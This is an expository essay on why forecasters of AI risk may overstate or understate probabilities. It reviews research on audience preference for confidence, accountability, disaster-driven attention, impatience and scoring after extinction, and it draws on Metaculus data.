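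Advisers respond to this preference. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Radzevick and Moore ran experiments in which some participants sold advice to others. Oneindia's *Confidence prevails over precision for advice seeking humans* (2009) appears to be an early account of the same work. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not which weights the adviser had chosen.

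Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes a game in which more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers' answers became increasingly precise as the game went on. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had already been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this tendency.

The escalation disappeared when buyers could only accept or refuse the advice of a single adviser. Radzevick and Moore found that advisers were overconfident even without rivals, and that overconfidence helped them sell their advice. Competition made them more overconfident, even when some advisers were better than others. An adviser with rivals has to sound surer than they do, whatever her evidence. A commentator who competes with dozens of others for one television interview is in much the same position.

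Preferring a confident adviser can be reasonable. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) note in *Cheap talk and credibility* that in many earlier studies advisers expressed whatever confidence they felt, and the confident ones were often more accurate. But once advisers know that confidence attracts buyers, those who know little can express it too, and buyers can learn less from it.

The demand for certainty also has limits. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) reports studies by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, who found that people like confident advisers but don't mind uncertain advice. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to reflect rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was highly certain. A forecaster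 who says firmly that the chance is 60% may therefore keep an audience that she might lose by apologising for not knowing.

### What a confident error costs

A confident witness can lose more credibility from a mistake than an unsure one. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge two witnesses to a car accident, one sure of her testimony and the other unsure. People believed the confident witness more at first. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, people now found the unsure witness more credible, even though the mistake had nothing to do with the accident.

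Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, explain this as a broken promise. A speaker who sounds sure stakes her reputation on the message, which gives listeners a reason to accept it. In three experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident person. They were more likely to follow the confident one, but trusted her less than the unconfident one once the advice turned out to be wrong. In two further experiments, people lost more trust in an adviser they had followed for her confidence than in one they had followed for her competence. If that holds outside the laboratory, people who believed a forecaster because she works at an AI company should lose less trust in her after a wrong forecast than people who believed her because she sounded certain.

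Comparing people's confidence with their record takes some effort. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults and children aged 5 and 6 both considered how confident and how accurate people had been. Only the adults discredited people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and they found this harder while doing a second task.

Sah and colleagues measured the penalty more precisely. In their first experiment, 184 people, most of them students, guessed the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. For the first five photographs, the adviser stated her confidence, and participants learned the correct weight after each guess. The adviser was either right all five times or off by 20 to 40 pounds each time. Afterwards, participants rated her credibility from 1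 to 5.

| Adviser's average confidence | Always right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| 30% | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped advisers who were right and hurt those who were wrong. The participants had strong evidence of overconfidence, because a well-calibrated adviser who was 95% sure each time would miss five independent questions in a row about once in three million attempts. Real audiences almost never get evidence that strong. Even so, the confident adviser scored only 0.6 points lower than an unsure adviser who had made the same mistakes.

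The experiment also measured how much advisers influenced participants. For the last five photographs, participants saw the adviser's estimates without confidence figures and received no feedback. They moved their own estimates 84% of the way towards those of an adviser who had been right before, and 54% of the way towards those of one who had been wrong. The adviser's earlier confidence made no significant difference. An overconfident adviser lost more esteem than a modest one with the same record, but did not lose measurably more influence.

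### Whether the audience checks

In their second experiment, Sah and colleagues varied whether participants could learn how accurate their adviser had been. They divided 377 people, again mostly students, into three groups. One group received this feedback free after each of five photographs, a second received none, and a third could buy it for one ticket in a lottery for a $100 prize. A perfect guess earned two tickets. The table shows how far participants moved towards their adviser's estimate.

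| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

The difference in the top row is small enough to be due to chance, and people in that group relied mainly on whether the adviser had been right. People who got no feedback followed confidence instead. They couldn't tell good advisers from bad ones, and they rated confident advisers as more credible (3.54 against 3.20).

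The results for the middle group are the most relevant to public forecasting, where a reader can usually look up a forecaster's record if she takes the time. Only 44% of participants ever bought feedback. They bought it in about 32% of rounds when the adviser was unsure but in only 13% when she was confident, so the advisers who most needed checking were checked least. People who bought no feedback moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers and 42% towards unsure ones, while confidence made no difference to those who did buy it. Since participants chose whether to buy, buyers and non-buyers may also have differed in other ways.

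The credibility ratings allow a rough estimate of how often an audience has to check. Without feedback, confidence was worth 0.34 points. With free feedback, it was worth 0.14 points to advisers who were always right and cost 0.59 points to those who were always wrong. If an adviser is equally likely to be either, confidence costs her an average of 0.225 points when the audience sees the results. She therefore gains by sounding sure unless the audience sees them more than

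0.34/(0.34 + 0.225) ≈ 60%

of the time. An adviser who is bound to be wrong gains unless the audience sees them more than 37% of the time. These figures are only illustrative. The 0.14 points could be chance, and in the group that had to pay for feedback, confidence increased advisers' influence but had no clear effect on their ratings.

### Expert Political Judgment

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent nearly two decades testing 284 experts who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. By 2003 they had given him more than 82,000 probability estimates, as he reports in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Many of the questions offered three possibilities, such as whether something would stay the same, increase or decrease.

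The experts did worse than simple statistical rules, including rules that only projected recent trends forward. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, conclude from this and other research that experts struggle to predict better than simple extrapolation in stable periods and better than random guessing in turbulent ones.

Tetlock also found that better-known experts tended to be less accurate, and that those in demand with the media were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. He connected this with a style of thinking in which people explain most events by one big idea. These people made more extreme forecasts and gave journalists a clearer story, while people who combined many partial explanations were more accurate and harder to quote. The correlation doesn't show that fame made anyone overconfident, because journalists may choose people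 who are already overconfident, but in either case the market for commentary hadn't removed overconfident experts.

Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* summarizes one of Tetlock's articles, and the summary suggests why bad results did so little damage. In 1988, for example, Tetlock asked specialists on the Soviet Union whether it would still exist in 1993. Across the research, experts who were at least 80% certain were right 45% of the time. Experts who had more reason to be surprised by events kept almost as much confidence in their theories as those who had less.

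Tetlock's book lists the experts' defences of their failed forecasts. Some said that the conditions attached to their forecast had never been met, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Others said that the predicted event had nearly happened, arguing for example that the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev could have saved communism, or that it would still happen, but later than predicted. Some replied that politics is too unpredictable to forecast, which doesn't explain why they had been so certain. Others said they had made the right mistake, because overestimating a danger was safer than underestimating it.

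Any of these defences can be true in a particular case, so Tetlock compared experts who had been wrong with experts who had been right. If small chance events often change history, some successful forecasts must have nearly failed. But while experts who had been wrong blamed luck, those who had been right very rarely admitted that they had almost been wrong. The defence that only the timing was off is especially weak for a timeline, because a timeline is mostly a claim about timing.

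Having a public reputation at stake may make people more stubborn. *Pride before the fall* (2017) combined four studies of people who kept investing in a failing course of action. Overconfident people were more likely to do this when their decisions were public, but not when they were private. A forecaster with thousands of readers may find it harder to abandon a bad forecast than one who kept the same forecast private.

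### Judging forecasters by results or by method

Tetlock's experts rarely had to answer to anyone for their accuracy. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed experiments on people who do have to justify their judgements. People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards its opinion, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right. Accountability encourages self-criticism only under fairly narrow conditions. People must know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must be well informed, interested in accuracy and legitimately entitled to ask, and people must expect it to judge how they reached their conclusion rather than the conclusion itself.

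That last condition distinguishes two kinds of accountability. Under outcome accountability, a forecaster answers for whether her forecasts prove accurate, while under process accountability she answers for how she made them, such as whether she checked how often similar events had happened and considered the case against her view. Someone who makes a lucky guess does well only under outcome accountability.

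Psychologists used to favour process accountability, which judges people on their method, because results depend partly on luck and the threat of blame makes people defensive. But when Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, asked people to predict outcomes from several unreliable clues, participants who answered for their method stuck too closely to the rules they had been given. Those who answered for results strayed too far from the rules. These errors resemble herding and exaggeration, although the participants were following or departing from a rule rather than a consensus.

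The Good Judgment Project, the team that recruited and named the superforecasters, tested accountability in a ten-month experiment during a forecasting tournament. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their results, their methods, both, or neither. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the control group. Those who answered for results were more accurate than those who answered for methods, and their advantage grew over time.

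Process accountability, in which forecasters answer for their methods, instead made them better at sharing what they knew. People who read their explanations made more accurate forecasts as a result. Forecasters who answered for both methods and results were more accurate than those judged on methods alone, and shared knowledge better than those judged on results alone. The best arrangement therefore depends partly on whether an organiser wants accurate individual forecasters or a group whose members learn from each other.

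The project's forecasters were also much better calibrated than Tetlock's earlier experts. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed three years of the project's data, in which thousands of people forecast hundreds of events. The forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3%, with most of the excess in their most confident forecasts. As events drew nearer and more information arrived, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate. Among people who had received training and worked in teams, the excess was 1%.

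Scoring may not explain the whole difference between the project forecasters' 3% excess confidence and the record of experts who were right 45% of the time when at least 80% sure. The forecasters had volunteered for a tournament, many had training, and their questions differed from the experts' and were mostly about the coming months. Chang and colleagues' randomised comparison is better evidence that accountability itself helps.

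*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, a 2017 dissertation supervised by Tetlock, reports that accountability generally didn't improve judgements on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made them worse. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are increasingly political, and nobody knows how random the outcome is.

### Blame for misses, then for false alarms

American intelligence agencies get plenty of feedback, but much of it is blame for single events. Tetlock and Mellers describe how critics faulted the agencies for failing to connect the clues that pointed to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for connecting too many clues when they concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An agency that misses a threat then warns more readily, raises false alarms and gets a reputation for crying wolf. This makes it reluctant to warn, until it misses another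 threat.

A hypothetical example shows why this does not improve accuracy. Suppose an agency assesses 100 countries that are heading for a crisis and 100 that are stable. It gives each country a danger score and issues a warning if the score is above a threshold. The scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the two averages are 1.5 standard deviations apart.

| Agency's policy | Crises missed | False alarms |
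|---|---|---|
| Threshold halfway between the averages | 23 | 23 |
| Lower threshold, after blame for a missed crisis | 7 | 50 |
| Higher threshold, after blame for a false alarm | 50 | 7 |
| Halfway again, but with averages 2 standard deviations apart | 16 | 16 |

Blame moves the agency between the second and third rows. Only better evidence or better analysis, as in the last row, reduces both kinds of error. Tetlock and Mellers stress that their curves for the agencies are speculative, because no one had measured how accurate the agencies were or how much they could improve.

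An agency might still have a good reason to choose the second row if missing a crisis does far more harm than a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers want to separate that choice from the forecast, with analysts stating the probability as accurately as they can and elected officials deciding how high it must be before they act. Officials may not welcome the job. Few would admit to tolerating even a small chance of missing a radiological bomb, but zero tolerance, taken literally, means accepting an unlimited number of false alarms.

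Analysts can also protect themselves from either kind of blame by being vague. Readers may take "could" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. Tetlock and Mellers give a hypothetical estimate about North Korea that would look wise whether its new leaders changed nothing, reformed the economy or launched a nuclear attack. Such vague estimates also prevent anyone from finding out whether the analyst was overconfident.

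Tetlock and Mellers propose giving numerical probabilities for clearly defined events and scoring large numbers of these forecasts. The agencies have objected that many of the events they forecast are unique and have no meaningful frequency. Tetlock and Mellers reply that hundreds of scored forecasts show how far to trust a forecaster, even though a single one doesn't. They are less sure that politicians want to know. Some politicians may see intelligence mainly as something to use when they are in power and attack when they aren't, and better measurements wouldn't change that.

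An audience that punishes false alarms will sometimes punish the most useful warnings, and scores can't fully solve this problem. If someone had known enough to predict the attacks of 2001, officials could have prevented them, and the prediction would then have looked like a false alarm.

### When the outcome is decades away

The preference for confident advisers doesn't depend on outcomes, so it should apply to a forecast for 2050 as much as to one for next week. But readers can penalize a confident error only after they learn the outcome. Like the participants who received no feedback, readers of a forecast for 2050 can't check it against the outcome, and they won't be able to for more than twenty years.

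Audiences can still judge a forecaster by her other predictions. The witness in Tenney and colleagues' experiment lost credibility over a detail unrelated to the accident, and an AI forecaster who is confidently wrong about next year may likewise lose credibility about 2050. This gives overconfident forecasters a reason to avoid short-range predictions, so a reader might treat the absence of such predictions as a warning sign. Judging forecasters this way also assumes that people who are overconfident about next year are overconfident about 2050, which no one has yet had time to test.

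Accountability for results loses most of its effect when the results aren't yet known. The advantage that Chang and colleagues found for it grew over ten months of regular questions, and a forecast about mid-century provides no such regular feedback. Forecasters can still be held accountable for their methods, which in that experiment was better than no accountability, but somebody has to decide which methods are good. Tetlock and Mellers complain that intelligence agencies taught all their trainees analytical techniques without any evidence that these improved accuracy. They suggest checking whether the analysts whose methods supervisors rate most highly also make the best forecasts. An organisation that forecasts AI risk could do the same with questions that resolve within a year, and would at least avoid rewarding methods that fail on those questions.

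We also can't assume that long-range forecasts will be as well calibrated as those of the Good Judgment Project. Its forecasters could revise their forecasts as events drew nearer, and they made many of their most confident forecasts when there was little left to learn. Someone who forecasts 2050 today has to state her confidence while almost all the relevant information is missing.

Alternating blame, however, can begin before the deadline. Critics can treat any quiet year as proof of a false alarm, and any serious incident as proof that the reassuring forecasters missed something. A few quiet years are very weak evidence against a forecast that gives catastrophe a 10% chance per decade, but readers may well conclude that the forecaster's critics were right.

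## Scores that count more in some outcomes than in others

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster an incentive to report her true probability only if a point is worth as much to her when the event happens as when it doesn't. Long-range forecasts of AI risk often don't meet this condition. Audiences take more interest in old forecasts after a disaster than after a quiet year. Most people would rather have a good score next year than in 2050, and a good score is worth nothing to anyone after human extinction. The same formula describes how each of these facts changes what a forecaster gains from the probability she reports.

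### How a weight changes the best forecast

An outcome-dependent weight is a factor by which a score matters more to the forecaster in one outcome than in another. Suppose she believes an event has probability p, and her score matters w times as much to her if the event happens. If she reports q under the quadratic rule, her expected loss is

wp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Raising q slightly reduces the first term at a rate of 2wp(1 − q) and increases the second at a rate of 2(1 − p)q. She does best where the two rates are equal, which gives

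q = wp/(wp + 1 − p).

Under the logarithmic rule, the two rates are wp/q and (1 − p)/(1 − q), and setting them equal gives the same answer. Every proper rule gives this answer, because the weight makes her choose the same forecast as an unweighted forecaster who believed the probability was wp/(wp + 1 − p).

The formula is simpler in odds, since the forecaster multiplies her odds by the weight w. A belief of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If w is 3, she reports odds of 3 to 9, which is 25%.

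| Belief | Report if w = 10 | If w = 3 | If w = ½ | If w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10% | 53% | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 91% | 75% | 33% | 0% |
| 90% | 99% | 96% | 82% | 0% |

A reader who knows the weight, w, can recover the forecaster's belief by dividing the reported odds by w. This fails when w is zero, because everyone then reports 0% whatever they believe.

### Attention after a disaster

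In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. In October 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each for involuntary manslaughter because they had not warned the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence of two years for the official. It is hard to imagine anyone prosecuting the group for the same advice if the earthquake hadn't happened.

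*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case and the press coverage of economists who foresaw the 2008 financial crisis to illustrate a general problem. The public often judges forecasts only after something extreme has happened, which rewards forecasters who predict calamity every time. The paper simulates 10,000 outcomes, each made up of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. An expert knows the predictable part and forecasts it honestly. A second forecaster always gives the long-run average, and an "extremist" adds two and a half standard deviations to the expert's forecast.

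| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist was by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the outcomes that make the news. The ranking changed in the same way when Lerch and colleagues used proper rules to score the forecasters' full probability distributions, because a proper rule stops being proper when applied only to selected outcomes.

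An audience that looks at forecasts only after disasters makes w infinite, so a forecaster who puts the chance of disaster above zero scores best by reporting 100%. Most audiences are less selective. Suppose journalists look up 60% of old forecasts after an AI disaster and 3% after a quiet year. Then w is 20, and someone who believes the chance of a disaster is 1% scores best by reporting 17%. Praise for people who warned and blame for people who reassured both encourage forecasters to overstate the risk.

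Forecasts can also get more attention when the event doesn't happen. If critics mostly revisit predictions of disaster that failed to come true by their deadlines, the weight is below 1 and forecasters have a reason to understate the danger. A commentator has this incentive if she expects to hear about her false alarms more often than the disasters she missed.

The dilemma is worst when events are hard to predict. In the simulation, the expert ranked first even on extreme outcomes once the predictable part was large enough. Lerch and colleagues also found the problem in real data, using four statistical models of American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A flexible model forecast growth a year ahead better than a simple one, with an average error score of 0.33 against 0.36. In roughly the weakest tenth of quarters, the simple model did better, with 0.87 against 0.97. Judged only on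 quarters of high inflation, all four models even appeared, implausibly, to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter.

Readers can avoid the trap by grouping forecasts by the probability the forecaster gave. It is fair to check how often events given a 20% chance took place, but not to judge forecasters only on the events that took place. An organiser who cares mainly about severe outcomes can build that concern into the questions. She might ask how many people AI accidents will kill in a year, then score the probability each forecaster gives that deaths will exceed each threshold above 1,000. She would do this every year, however many people died. With this scoring, the expert ranks first again in the simulation.

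Scores that give more weight to severe outcomes work poorly when those outcomes are so rare that none appears in the data. The forecaster who gave them the lowest probability then gets the best score, whether or not she was right. Lerch and colleagues simulated a case in which extreme outcomes were more common than one of two forecasts implied. As they raised the threshold for an extreme outcome, the better forecast won their tests less and less often, and the worse one won more often under two of the three weighted scores.

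### Why impatience favours early dates

Forecasters can also value outcomes differently because of when the score arrives. Hoga and Lehmann start with a best-of-three series between Alice and Bob, in which Alice has won the first match. A forecaster must give the probability that Alice wins the series. The forecaster gets the score right after the second match if Alice wins it, but otherwise has to wait for the third match, whoever wins in the end.

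Suppose each match is a coin toss. Alice has a 50% chance of winning the series in the second match and a 25% chance of winning it in the third, so the honest forecast is 75%. Suppose also that the forecaster values a score after the second match 20% more than one after the third. Two thirds of Alice's series wins come in the second match, so the average weight on her winning is 1 + ⅔ × 0.2, or about 1.13, and the best report is 77%. If the question were whether Bob will win, the same forecaster would say 23% instead of 25%, because the series can end in the second match only if Bob loses.

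Many questions about AI, such as whether it will reach some capability by 2046, can resolve "yes" at any time before the deadline but can't resolve "no" until then. Hoga and Lehmann call such events time-varying, and they call events like elections, whose dates everyone knows in advance, time-fixed.

Their main theorem covers forecasts that give a probability for every date. It assumes a continuous version of the quadratic rule, paid out when the event happens or when the deadline passes. Let F(t) be the forecaster's honest probability that the event happens by time t, let T be the date on which she receives her score, and let r be the rate at which she discounts the future. Her best report is

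G(t) = F(t) × E[e^(−rT) | T ≤ t] / E[e^(−rT)].

Here e^(−rT) is the present value of a point received at time T. The numerator averages this value over only the cases where the event happens by t, and the denominator averages it over all cases. Early points are worth more, so the ratio is never below 1, and she never understates the chance that the event will have happened by a given date. In effect, she multiplies the probability of each date by the value of a point on that date, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. This moves probability from later dates to earlier ones.

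Suppose she thinks AI will reach a capability within 20 years and considers every date in that period equally likely.

| Annual discount rate | Reported chance within 10 years | Reported median |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (honest) | 50% | 10 years |
| 5% | 62% | 7.6 years |
| 10% | 73% | 5.7 years |
| 20% | 88% | 3.4 years |

As the discount rate rises without limit, the best report puts all the probability on the earliest possible date. The theorem holds for any discounting in which later points are never worth more than earlier ones.

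Impatience also raises the reported chance that the event will happen. Suppose she gives an event a 10% chance over the next 20 years, spread evenly, and discounts at 10% a year. A score is worth on average 0.43 of its full value if the event happens and 0.14 if she must wait for the deadline, so the weight is about 3.2 and she reports 26%. If the 10% chance were over one year instead, the weight would be 1.05 and she would report 10.5%, so the incentive hardly matters in a one-year tournament.

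### Evidence from Metaculus

Hoga and Lehmann tested the theory on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions from the site's launch in 2015 to August 2024. The site awards points soon after a question resolves, so a forecaster who predicts an unscheduled event gets her points early only if it happens early. They classified the questions by hand and found 775 about scheduled events and 798 about unscheduled events that could resolve early as yes but not as no. They then compared the calibration of 202 active forecasters on the two sets, using about 216,000 forecasts.

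Forecasts of scheduled events were nearly well calibrated. Of the scheduled events given a 25% chance, 23.2% happened, compared with 17.1% of the unscheduled events given the same chance. The table shows the average forecast the fitted model implies for events that happened with a given frequency.

| How often the events happened | Average forecast, scheduled events | Average forecast, unscheduled events |
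|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 52% | 58% |
| 70% | 70% | 79% |

The two sets of questions cover different subjects. Elections account for about 25% of the forecasts on scheduled events and 3% of those on unscheduled ones, while technology accounts for 3% and 10.5%, respectively. Hoga and Lehmann gave more weight to forecasts on under-represented topics to balance the sets, and they compared forecasts by the same person in case different people chose different questions. Neither adjustment changed the result much, and it also held when they kept only each person's first or last forecast on each question. Impatience should distort first forecasts more, since they involve a longer wait. The estimated effect was slightly larger for first forecasts, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

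The pattern is strong evidence that forecasts of unscheduled events on Metaculus were too high, but weaker evidence that impatience was the reason, because people may also overestimate how often dramatic things happen. To address this, Hoga and Lehmann examine 197 questions about events that could be ruled out early but couldn't happen early, such as Germany winning the 2018 World Cup. Impatience should lower those forecasts, and on average they were lower than forecasts of scheduled events that happened equally often. This is hard to explain by a general tendency to overestimate dramatic events. But the pattern was less clear than in the main comparison, and most of the questions were about sport and other competitions, so there was too little variety for the full analysis.

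The effect is also somewhat larger than the theory easily explains. The average forecast in the data looked 227 days ahead. If an event is equally likely to happen on any day of such a period, a forecaster would raise a forecast from 33% to 36% if they valued points a year away at about 60% of points today, and from 70% to 79% only if they valued them at about 25%. Some people may be that impatient about points on a website, but another cause may well have contributed. Hoga and Lehmann, however, suspect that the data understate the incentive, because people dislike misreporting and may not know exactly how the site scores them.

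Another difficulty is that many questions depend on the same events. If the war in Ukraine had gone differently, many forecasts would have been right or wrong together. Hoga and Lehmann think that balancing topics would have revealed such a problem, though it can't create independent histories. They also assume that harder questions make forecasts less precise without making them systematically too high.

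The results provide little direct evidence about forecasts of AI catastrophe. Only 2% to 3% of the forecasts concerned AI, and half had horizons of 118 days or less. In the fitted model, the gap between the two sets disappears for events that happen less than about 3% of the time, and many forecasts of catastrophe are in that range. The theory predicts a much larger distortion over decades, but the long-range questions that could test it haven't resolved.

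### Early arrivals make forecasts look too low

Checking long-range forecasts before their deadlines introduces a statistical bias in the opposite direction. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, points out that a disproportionate number of the events already settled came early.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 AI milestones a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, spread evenly over that time. If she is perfectly calibrated, about ten will arrive in the first two years. Those questions resolve "yes", but no question can resolve "no" until the ten years are over. A critic who looks only at resolved questions after two years will see that every event happened, although she gave each a 50% chance, and may conclude that she badly underestimated AI progress.

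In 2008 the US Geological Survey published probabilities of earthquakes in California over the following 30 years. It gave one area less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7, and in 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck there. The forecasts can't be properly judged until 2038, because areas that have been quiet so far could still have earthquakes. Lehmann found that only 35 of 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions had deadlines after August 2024, when he collected the data, but including them raised the share of events that happened, for a given forecast, by about 1.5 percentage points.

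This bias comes from how people select the data, whereas impatience changes the forecasts themselves, and each can partly hide the other. Researchers can easily fix the selection problem by leaving out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, as Hoga and Lehmann did and as Metaculus does in its public track record. Better still, forecasters can give a probability for each year, so that researchers can score each year once it ends.

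### What organisers can do about impatience

Hoga and Lehmann discuss four ways to deal with the incentive to predict early arrival. An organiser could pay more for later scores to make up for the wait. With a discount rate of 10%, she would have to multiply a score received after 20 years by about 7.4. But she would need to know the discount rate, which probably differs between people, and the payments would be harder to understand.

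An organiser could instead hold back every score until a fixed date, even if the event happens earlier. Forecasters would then be scored at the same time whatever the outcome, so impatience would no longer favour any of them. Hoga and Lehmann consider this the best choice in most fields because it is simple. But a fixed date in 2046 is too far away to motivate anyone, and a nearer one leaves the question about 2046 unanswered. The organiser could set a series of dates to get a probability for each interval. She still can't control informal rewards. If someone predicts on social media that AI will cause a major blackout, and it does so next month, their followers will admire them right away, even if formal scores are held back until the end of the decade.

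Removing the rewards altogether would remove the incentive, but also a reason to be accurate. It would be difficult too, since reputation alone seems enough to produce the effect on Metaculus.

The last option is to leave the incentive alone and correct the forecasts afterwards. With a weight of 3.2, a reader would turn a forecast of 26% back into 10%. But if the forecaster really believed 26%, the correction would cut her estimate by more than half. Correcting AI forecasts this way would require a reliable estimate of the weight for questions that take decades to resolve, which nobody has.

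A better scoring formula isn't enough by itself. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) introduced a score averaged over time and claimed that this settled a concern about how the site treated questions that resolved early. Averaging can stop forecasters from getting undeserved credit when a question resolves early, but it doesn't make them more willing to wait for their points.

### No one collects a score after extinction

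A score has zero weight if humanity goes extinct, so a forecaster who cares only about her score should report a 0% probability of extinction, whether she believes the chance is one in a million or 90%. The discussion *some global catastrophic risk estimates*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a Metaculus user who recommended assigning "the lowest possible probability" to human extinction by 2100. He reasoned that he would collect the most points if humanity survived and that nobody would care if it didn't. His logic is sound, though he called the comment "pseudo humorous".

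The lowest probability that Metaculus accepts is 0.1%. If humanity survives, someone who believes the chance of extinction is 10% would gain about 10 points by entering 0.1% instead, while someone who believes it is 1% would gain less than one point. The incentive always favours the lowest number, but it is very weak for people who already consider extinction unlikely.

At least some forecasters ignore this incentive. By January 2025, 44 people had answered the Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. Their median forecast was 1%, but their mean was 19.1%. If everyone counted equally, the higher half must have averaged at least 37%, which makes no sense as a way to earn points. Those forecasters may have been sincere or may have wanted to alarm readers, and it isn't possible to tell which from the numbers.

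The usual remedies also fail when extinction would leave no one to receive a score. If a score matters half as much to forecasters in one outcome, an organiser can double the points for that outcome, but extra points don't help if the score counts for nothing. Readers can't correct the forecasts either, because people with very different beliefs would all report the same number. Forecasters therefore have to receive any reward for an honest forecast of extinction before it happens.

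Disasters short of extinction can have a small but nonzero weight. An AI takeover in Paul Christiano's sense might leave survivors, but they probably wouldn't keep scoring forecasts. Suppose half of the catastrophes covered by a question would leave the forecasting site and its audience intact. The weight is then ½, and someone who believes the probability of catastrophe is 10% does best to report about 5%.

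### When the weights pull in opposite directions

All of these weights can apply to a single forecast, and they multiply if they are independent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of four events a 10% chance of happening in the next 20 years, spread evenly over that period. She discounts at 10% a year, which gives a weight of 3.2, and expects three times as much attention after a disaster as after quiet years. The third column gives the assumed chance that her score will still matter after the event.

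| Event | Weight from attention | Chance that scores still matter | Combined weight | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a commercial milestone | 1 | 100% | 3.2 | 26% |
| An AI accident kills a thousand people | 3 | 100% | 9.6 | 52% |
| An AI catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 3 | 10% | 0.96 | 10% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The forecaster considers all four events equally likely, but her best reports range from 0% to 52%. She would look alarmist about accidents and complacent about extinction. Her forecast for the large catastrophe would be almost honest, but only because her incentives to exaggerate happen to cancel her incentive to understate. If such a catastrophe had a 50% chance of leaving scores intact, she would report 35%.

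These weights are invented, and other reasonable choices would reverse the bias. An audience that mainly mocks failed predictions of doom could bring the weight from attention below 1. Impatience favours predictions of arrival if only arrival can settle the question early, but sceptics who are praised each year that nothing happens don't have to wait for the deadline either. Theory alone therefore can't establish whether published forecasts of AI risk are too high or too low. It suggests that timelines and forecasts of extinction may be biased in opposite directions, so evidence that people forecast milestones too early is no reason to assume that they also overestimate the risk of extinction.

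### Do sincere forecasters respond to incentives?

Many people who forecast AI risk would object that they say what they believe and don't care about points. This objection deserves to be taken seriously because research by Johannes Abeler and others (2019), which Hoga and Lehmann cite, found that people strongly prefer to be honest and to be seen as honest. Hoga and Lehmann expect forecasters to compromise between honesty and reward by reporting numbers that differ somewhat from what they believe.

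A small change to the model shows what such a compromise looks like. Suppose the forecaster also suffers a cost of k times the squared distance between her report and her belief. Under the quadratic rule, her best report becomes

q = (w + k)p/(wp + 1 − p + k).

If she believes 10% and her weight is 3, she reports 25% when k is zero, 18% when k is 1 and 13% when k is 5. If her weight is zero, she reports 0%, 5% and 8.5% for the same values of k. Honesty reduces the distortion but doesn't change its direction. Extinction forecasts may benefit most from a little honesty, because misreporting a small belief gains so few points.

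A few forecasters are openly strategic. Sempere and Lawsen quote one, ranked in the top 1% on a forecasting site, who commented on a question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law. He wrote that he would get a lot of points if it did, and that the question could resolve negatively only after about five years, by which time he probably wouldn't care about his forecasts on the site.

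People who treat their scores as feedback can learn to give the answers that score well without deciding to misreport. Sempere and Lawsen describe a question on Good Judgment's public site about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The crowd's forecast started far too high, as the site's flawed scoring rule would encourage, but Sempere and Lawsen don't think the forecasters planned this.

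An audience can also bias the forecasts it hears by choosing whom to listen to, even if every forecaster is sincere. Suppose 100 forecasters have the same evidence about an AI disaster, and half say 5% while the other half say 20%. Broadcasters will want to interview the people who said 20% if the disaster happens, but few will seek out the people who said 5% if it doesn't. After several disasters of different kinds, the best-known forecasters will tend to be those who lean towards high numbers.

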